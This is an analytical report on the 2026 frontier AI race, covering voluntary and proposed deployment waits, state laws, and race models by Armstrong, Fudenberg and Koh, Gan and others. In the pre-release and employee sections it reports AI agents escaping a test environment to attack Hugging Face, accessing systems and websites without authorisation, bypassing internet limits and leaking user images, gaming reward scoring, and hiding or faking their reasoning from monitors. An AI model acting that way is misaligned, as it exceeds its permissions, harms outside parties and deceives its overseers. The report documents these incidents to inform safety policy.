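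METR listed reasons its estimate might be too high. The index uses tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may improve faster on those than on research that requires judgement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the latest year look better by comparison. METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about such obstacles several times during the investigation. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also thinks a stall is unlikely, because its curves have not yet flattened.

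Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, but he accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. A rival trying to estimate Anthropic's lead therefore knows roughly how fast Anthropic is moving but not how it does so, and that may be enough to make the rival speed up.

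### Accidents that happened before release

A test just before release comes too late to prevent an accident during training or internal use. By then the model may have been running programs on the developer's computers for weeks, sometimes with internet access.

The July break-in at Hugging Face began while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment it believed was isolated. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face's systems over three days. METR later counted about 1,200 agents in the test, of which about 700 had joined the attack, and concluded that they had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents were probably responsible.

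Anthropic disclosed a similar problem in its prospectus, according to Freedom Bunker. Four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. In late July the British government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

Both companies then paused some of their work. In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also moving resources to safety. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) says Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Each team had to meet security goals before returning to its old work.

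| Developer | What it paused | How long the pause lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Its riskier training tasks | Several weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | From September; end unclear |

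OpenAI's September pause followed new incidents. In one, an agent on a training task bypassed the limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot service. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* adds that this leaked users' images, and that there was also unauthorised access to government websites. After OpenAI published its proposal for limits on intelligence on 30 November, Webtekno still could not tell whether the pause had ended.

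This pause was the most relevant to internal deployment because it covered running the models with tools as well as training them. A model without tools can still answer a researcher's questions, but it can't run experiments. The August pauses were narrower. A company can stop one training run while its researchers keep using the models they already have.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and companies still seemed to lack serious preventive controls. In each case the developer alone decided when to stop and when it was safe to start again.

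### What employees told Axios

On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. Mills had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests.

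They were particularly worried about two problems. In reinforcement learning, a more capable model gets better at finding ways to cheat for a high score. Developers have tried to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but some of the newest models reportedly hide that reasoning or write a false version that satisfies the people checking it.

Hidden reasoning is an especially serious problem in a model that does AI research. If such a model writes training code or chooses data, an unnoticed fault could carry over into its successor. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) says that OpenAI has found its models harder to monitor as they become more capable, and that it wants the test for passing the first limit on intelligence to focus on whether developers can still monitor them.

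Some of Mills's sources thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also a debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, but it would leave the most powerful models doing the most sensitive work, with fewer outsiders able to see how they behaved.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson responded to the point about internal use by saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic said its responsibility began in training, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

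The sources were anonymous and the report gives no test results, so outsiders can't judge how bad the failures were. People worried enough to talk to a journalist may be more worried than their colleagues. But the summer's incidents make the claims easier to believe, and neither company denied the problem in its answer.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 already partly covers internal use. A large developer must explain in its published framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. It must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of any such assessments, normally every three months. The public has no right to request these summaries.

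The law does not require a developer to wait or ask permission before using a new model. Amodei groups SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency measures, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

### Fourteen days or ninety

Amodei's proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days would go further. In his essay of 30 November, he described recursive self-improvement as a range of activities, from ordinary jobs that companies have given to AI for years, such as writing code to filter data, to a model building its successor with no human involvement. He thinks AI can't yet do the latter but may be able to soon. A waiting period would draw a line between the two.

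Anthropic's 14-day wait is an experiment, and its researchers may still use a new model for safety work during it. The company may lengthen the wait over time and has separately delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*.

A 14-day wait to use a new model would set a company's research back by less than 14 days, because the researchers can keep working with the previous model. If the old model makes research 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it twice as fast, then in 14 days with the old model the researchers do what would have taken about 11 days with the new one. They lose less than three days. For a company perhaps three months ahead of its American rivals, that is about 3% of its lead, whereas the full 14 days would be about 15%. On the same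 assumptions, a 90-day wait would set the company back 18 days, or a fifth of its lead.

The burden of waiting also depends on how often new models arrive. Anthropic finished three between July and October. If it trains one every six weeks and all of them count as advances, a 14-day wait would apply a third of the time. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be longer than the gap between models, so researchers would always be working with a model at least one generation behind the newest. However, Amodei's proposed law would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities".

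The wait is also meant to give people time to study the new model before it helps build another. Two weeks is short for that. According to one tester, some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities took two months to find, which is about the minimum that Amodei wants the law to require.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the voluntary wait almost worthless. He calculates that if AI needed six more generations to pass beyond Anthropic's control, six 14-day waits would postpone that by at most 84 days. He thinks a company that believes it may be on track to destroy the world should delay that by any means it can, whatever its rivals do. Anthropic has not gone nearly that far. It could adopt the 60-day wait now, without a law, but its American rivals would not have to follow.

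## What race models and experiments say about a leader's incentives

Whether a company that also wants to win would slow down as much as Häggström asks depends on its incentives. History is a poor guide to those incentives because no episode can be rerun with a longer lead. Economists and political scientists have therefore built models in which they can lengthen the lead and hold everything else constant. The results depend on the models' assumptions, so they still need to be checked against real episodes.

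### How a lead pays for safety

Askell and colleagues expected that a leader far ahead of its rivals would have less reason to trade safety for speed. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already worked out a precise version of this idea in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, which ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

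Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead of the nearest follower by *D*. How safe can the leader be and still win the race?

1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing less than *s* − *D*.
2. If the follower wins in this way, its chance of a safe success, and so its payoff, is just under *s* − *D*.
3. If it loses, its payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*, the leader's chance of success multiplied by what that success is worth to the follower.
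4. The follower therefore prefers to lose if *s* − *D* is no more than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants to win as safely as possible, so it chooses *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is larger than 1. With an enmity of 0.5, this gives:

| Lead | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, the follower could win with safety just under 0.25. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds half the time, and the follower values that success at 0.5. The follower's expected payoff is then also 0.25, so it gains nothing by overtaking.

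In the formula, a longer lead makes a leader safer, as intuition suggests, but enmity matters just as much. With a lead of 0.25, a leader can maintain complete safety if enmity is 0.25, but only a quarter of that if enmity is 1. This fits two of the historical cases quite well. Berg could postpone his experiment in 1971 because he didn't much mind if another biologist got there first. Truman knew he was ahead on the hydrogen bomb, but he minded a Soviet victory so much that he still did not wait.

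The model fits de Havilland and Castle Bravo badly. It assumes that a developer knows how much safety it is giving up, whereas the Comet's engineers thought their cabin was extremely strong and the bomb's designers thought lithium-7 would add little to the yield. A longer lead would have helped them only if they had used the time to test the right thing. The model's units are also abstract, so nobody can say whether a six-month lead in AI corresponds to 0.1 or 0.5.

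### When the leader misjudges its lead

Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a leader that misjudges its lead, though this must be common in AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", so rivals are likely to judge the balance differently.

The formula can be extended to cover such mistakes, although the original paper does not include this extension. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the true lead is 0.25. The follower knows the true lead and sees the leader's chosen level of safety before choosing its own.

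| Lead the leader believes it has | Leader's safety | Who wins | Chance of disaster | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | Leader | 80% | 0.2 |
| 0.25 (correct) | 0.5 | Leader | 50% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | Follower | About 25% | About 0.375 |

A leader that believes it is barely ahead cuts its safety level to 0.2, even though it could have won with 0.5. A leader that overestimates its lead takes every precaution and loses, because the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.75 and gains more from that than the 0.5 it would get from the leader's certain success.

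A leader's overconfidence makes the race safer than a correct estimate would. It also leaves the leader better off than underconfidence would, because the leader doesn't hate the follower and benefits somewhat if the follower succeeds.

If enmity is 1, this reverses. A leader that underestimates its lead still wins, but with a payoff of 0.1 instead of 0.25. One that overestimates its lead loses the race and gets nothing. A government that thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster therefore has a reason to assume that the rival is close, as American planners did during the missile gap. The assumption protects it from losing but raises the chance of a disaster, in this example from 75% to 90%.

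### Is it safer not to know?

Armstrong and colleagues also compared races in which the teams know different amounts, and found that more information usually makes disaster more likely. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
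| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this example with two teams, if neither knows who is ahead, the average gain from cutting corners is too small to be worth the risk. Teams that know they are close together have a strong reason to cut corners. The number of teams matters even more than whether they know who is ahead, which supports the worry that every split from OpenAI made the race more dangerous.

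On this view, OpenAI's promise to publish its perplexity figures might do harm by helping rivals see how close they were. But Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) studies a similar model and finds that information can calm a race as well as intensify it. Competitors who learn that they are far apart can put more effort into safety, while those who learn that they are close may race harder. Accurate news about Soviet missiles would have been calming, as would news in 1943 that Germany had no serious bomb project.

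### Followers close enough to gamble

In the models so far, close races are the most dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, reaches a different conclusion for bitter enemies. In its model, two states learn more about a risky technology over time, and each decides whether to use it now or wait to understand the dangers better.

If enmity is moderate, or the follower is too far behind to have much chance of winning, the follower doesn't gamble with safety, and the risk of disaster rises if it catches up. If enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, it may be able to win only by cutting corners on safety. Catching up then makes the race safer, because the follower no longer needs to gamble. Stafford and colleagues add that a capable follower may also frighten the leader into taking more risks.

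Uber's self-driving unit resembles this follower. It had the money and engineers to compete with Waymo, but it was behind and gave up a safeguard, the second operator in each car. Douglas is a milder example, since it skipped a DC-8 prototype to catch up with Boeing. Germany's bomb project doesn't fit, because Germany chose not to gamble even though it was about as hostile as a follower can be and had some of the world's best physicists.

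A large lead over a hostile and capable rival may therefore be less reassuring than it looks. Chip restrictions, for example, may slow a rival, but they could also give it a reason to take risks that it would not take if the race were even.

### Releasing before the rival does

The models above treat safety as something that slows a developer down. In a preemption model, the product improves the longer the developer waits to release it, but the fear of coming second makes the developer release it too soon. Qi's unreviewed preprint gives a simple example with two equal firms.

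After *t* periods of work, each firm's model has quality 1 − exp(−*t*), where exp(*x*) means 2.718 to the power *x*. Quality rises quickly at first and then levels off toward 1. The firms discount future income at a rate of 0.1 per period, so a release at time *t* is worth

*V*(*t*) = exp(−0.1*t*) × (1 − exp(−*t*))

multiplied by the firm's share of the market. A firm with no rival maximises *V* by waiting 2.40 periods, when *V* is about 0.715.

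Now suppose there are two firms, and whoever releases first gets a share *a* of the market. The other gets 1 − *a*. Once a firm has lost the chance to be first, it has no more reason to hurry, so it waits until 2.40 as a lone firm would. Going first becomes worthwhile at the moment when

*a* × *V*(*t*) = (1 − *a*) × 0.715

Until that moment, a firm would rather release second with a better product, but afterward each firm wants to release just before the other, so neither can safely wait.

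| Share for the first firm | First release | Quality at release |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 2.40 | 0.91 |
| 55% | 1.05 | 0.65 |
| 60% | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.18 |

In this model, even a small first-mover advantage leads a firm to release much earlier. Delaying release from time 1.05 to 2.40 would raise the value of the release by only 22%, the same gain as having a 55% share instead of a 45% share. The last improvements to a product are worth little to the firm, so it gives them up first. In practice, these may include the tests that find rare faults.

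The firm acts on the advantage it expects, which it may overestimate, as Microsoft did with Bing. OpenAI's rush to release ChatGPT fits the model only partly, because the company feared a rival's launch but its staff expected a small prize. Watson for Oncology does not fit, because IBM had no rival to beat to market.

Comparing equal firms cannot show the effect of a technical lead. For unequal firms, Qi says in one part of the preprint that the faster firm races harder, but predicts in another that a firm with a large jump in capability will wait. The second answer follows better from the model's logic, because a leader only has to release just before its follower would be willing to. If the first firm to release gets 60% of the market and the follower learns half as fast as the leader, that moment comes at about 1.14 instead of 0.72. The leader can use the extra time to raise its quality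 from 0.51 to 0.68. So a lead should make a firm more patient here too, as it does in Armstrong's model.

Qi's conclusion that both firms release at the same moment also looks doubtful, as does using it to explain why four frontier models came out within days of each other in November 2025. If the first firm to release gets a 60% share, each firm would get about 0.24 by releasing together at 0.72, but 0.29 by waiting while the other goes first. One of them should therefore wait, so something else probably caused the cluster of releases.

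Qi also claims that a compulsory delay before release would make models worse, because firms would stop improving them sooner to start the waiting period first. This assumes that a firm cannot change its model during the wait. But the wait reduces the value of coming first and of coming second by the same proportion, so firms should stop development exactly when they would have anyway and release models of the same quality later. The algebra in the preprint's appendix points to this result.

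Qi's case for minimum safety standards is sounder. If no firm may release a model below a certain quality, a firm in a hurry gains no advantage until its model reaches that quality. The same reasoning supports Amodei's proposal to hold back models whose safeguards lag behind.

### Letting a follower catch up

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each firm can change its speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances by itself at a speed *g*, slower than racing. There is no danger while the better firm's model stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes further, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

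A firm's profit grows by a rate *a* for each unit of its own capability and shrinks by a rate *b* for each unit of its rival's. Racing is faster than keeping pace with safety by 1 − *g*. This gives two thresholds for the risk of disaster:

- If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, the profits of each grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*). If the risk is lower than this, racing is better even when both do it.
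- If the rival is going to race anyway, a firm that slows down gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*a*. If the risk is higher than this, slowing down for a while pays even against a rival that never will.

With *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. When the risk lies between them, racing and keeping pace with safety are both stable outcomes, so the leader's choice depends on what it expects the follower to do.

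Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a leader that is slightly ahead of its rival and exactly level with safety. If the leader expects the follower to slow down after drawing level, it slows down and lets the follower catch up. If it expects the follower to keep racing, it races too, because slowing down would gain only a short period of safety and lose the lead. In their example, however, slowing down against a follower that keeps racing is worth only 1.5% less than racing.

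In Armstrong's model, a leader uses its lead to take precautions and still wins, whereas here it gives up the lead to make a shared slowdown possible. It does this only when safety research is not too far behind. If the leader's models are already far beyond what safety research can handle, it would have to wait too long for that research to catch up, so it prefers to keep racing.

Fermi and Rabi proposed something similar in 1949, when they made their refusal of the hydrogen bomb depend on what other countries did. The biologists' 1974 moratorium was also similar, since each laboratory expected the others to stop. But the American government went ahead with the hydrogen bomb and MIRVs, partly because it doubted the Soviet Union would hold back.

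### Why hidden models make waiting harder

A slowdown of this kind depends on each firm noticing quickly when the other breaks it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between development and deployment, during which other firms cannot see the new model. A firm can race in secret during that delay, and by the time its rival responds, the firm has a lead that the rival cannot remove.

With the numbers above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant risk of 0.9 beyond the safety limit, their formula implies that the slowdown can hold despite a delay of up to 0.61 units of time. If the risk is only 0.6, the limit falls to 0.09. One unit is the time in which a racing firm could multiply its profits by about seven if its rival stood still. When the risk is moderate, even a brief period of secrecy may therefore end a slowdown.

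The internal AI models of 2026 create this kind of delay because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can see what the other is training. Fudenberg and Koh think outside evaluators such as METR could help by shortening the time before a rival learns of progress inside a company. OpenAI's complaint in September that it could not tell whether others were being as careful closely fits Fudenberg and Koh's model.

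This seems to contradict Armstrong's finding that information is dangerous, but the two models differ in how often competitors make decisions. Armstrong's teams decide only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can only respond by gambling. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep responding to each other, and each can threaten to resume racing if the other does. AI companies train and release several models a year, so Fudenberg and Koh's model describes them better. Armstrong's would fit better if one breakthrough decided the whole contest.

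An important weakness of Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, is that a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until the firm deploys it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, and Anthropic's unreleased models were already speeding up its research. Secret development is therefore more dangerous, and more valuable to the firm, than in their model.

### How much haste comes from the prize

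A developer may go too fast because it wants to win, or because others would bear much of the harm if something went wrong. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate these two causes in a model of three equal laboratories.

The model covers the period between the development of an AI that can automate AI engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the laboratories race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If they followed a common rule that served their joint interests, it would last 69 months and the chance would be about 4%.

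Gan then removes the two causes one at a time. Removing the prize for coming first eliminates more than 90% of the difference in risk, but the prize seems less important if Gan first makes each laboratory count all the danger it creates. Averaged over both orders, the prize explains 65% of the difference, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

These figures are illustrations rather than estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. The paper shows that if laboratories race at this speed, concern for their own share of the danger is unlikely to slow them much while the prize remains. Because these inputs were assumed, it cannot show that laboratories will race this fast.

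In Gan's model, one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown. Google's release of Gemini 4 Neon during Anthropic's training delay is at most weak evidence for this. All three laboratories in the model start at the same level, so we can learn little from it about a leader that could slow its rivals by giving them less to copy.

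If every laboratory published its discoveries at once, none could get ahead, and in the model they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. Real companies publish late and withhold some discoveries, so a follower can copy some of the leader's work while the leader still has a lead to protect.

### A race with real players

These models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how people actually behaved in a simple race.

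Participants recruited online played in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved their company forward by 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it by 1.5. Unsafe also earned a player more immediately, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, which the players split if they tied.

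Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Under these rules, a single Unsafe choice could greatly raise a player's score. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would tie and get 59 points each. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win and get 110.4 points. In the most dangerous group, the player would have a 10% chance of losing those points, so the expected score would still be about 99. But if both players in that group always chose Unsafe, they would tie again and expect only about 7 points each.

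The researchers registered two main predictions before the experiment, and both failed. People did not choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either. The researchers added the group with a 10% maximum later.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. They used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an Unsafe choice. A coefficient of 0 means no effect, and a negative one means an Unsafe choice becomes less likely.

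| Factor | Coefficient | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent chose Unsafe in the last round | 0.607 | 0.002 |
| Each step ahead, after both players chose Safe | −0.296 | 0.048 |
| The same, leaving out the player's first-round choice | −0.238 | 0.113 |
| Change in the effect of each step ahead if the player had just chosen Unsafe | +0.466 | 0.011 |

The *p*-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if the factor had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

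The opponent's behaviour had the clearest effect. The odds of an Unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had chosen Unsafe (coefficient 0.607). Google's code red after the launch of ChatGPT was a similar response to a rival.

The evidence about leads is much weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being one step further ahead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This would lower a 50% probability of choosing Unsafe to about 43%. But the effect is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice.

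The pattern also seems to reverse for a player who has just chosen Unsafe while the opponent chose Safe. The two coefficients add up to +0.170, so each step ahead goes with somewhat higher odds of choosing Unsafe again. Perhaps people who got ahead by taking risks kept doing what had worked. That would fit a company built for speed, like Cruise. But the researchers searched for these patterns after their predictions had failed, so other experiments need to confirm them.

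Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure. Their experiment does not test this directly, because every participant had a rival and the prize never changed. The players also risked only their own winnings. A company that releases a dangerous model puts other people at risk, so it may be more reckless than the players, or more careful because it fears lawsuits and regulators. The players could also always see exactly how far ahead they were, but AI companies cannot.

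### Protein structures and disk drives

Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025) studies working structural biologists, who determine the shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. The database records how well each structure fits the experimental data, so Hill and Stein could measure the quality of the work without relying on anyone's opinion.

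Hill and Stein found that the most promising proteins attracted the most competition, and that scientists worked out their structures faster but less well. These proteins might simply be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein also looked at scientists in large publicly funded projects, whose jobs depended less on publishing first. The pattern was weaker among them, which suggests that the race caused at least part of the drop in quality.

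Winning such a race brought only a modest advantage. In a companion paper, *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein estimated that the losing team still received about 45% of the two papers' combined citations. The structural biologists they surveyed overestimated the penalty for losing. In Qi's model, a 55 to 45 split is enough to shorten the wait from 2.40 periods to 1.05, and scientists who expect a worse split would hurry more.

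OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o seems to fit the same pattern, since the company spent only a single week on it before an important launch. Waymo does not fit, because it took 11 years to open a driverless service to the general public even though driverless taxis were a huge prize with many competitors. One reason may be that a company whose car injures someone can lose its permits within weeks, as Cruise did, whereas a poorly determined protein structure mostly causes trouble for later researchers.

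Unlike Hill and Stein, who show how competition affects quality, Josh Lerner compares leaders with followers in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997). He tracked makers of computer disk drives from 1971 to 1988. The firms competed to store more data in the same space, so Lerner could see who was ahead at any time and who made the next improvement. Firms that trailed the leader were the most likely to improve their drives.

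Lerner's result is consistent with the idea that followers try harder, and with Google's efforts after ChatGPT appeared. However, Lerner measured innovation, and a firm can innovate quickly without neglecting safety. The result also fits poorly with Anthropic in 2026, which sped up while it was ahead. Unlike a leading AI lab, a leading disk-drive maker could not use its best product to help design the next one.
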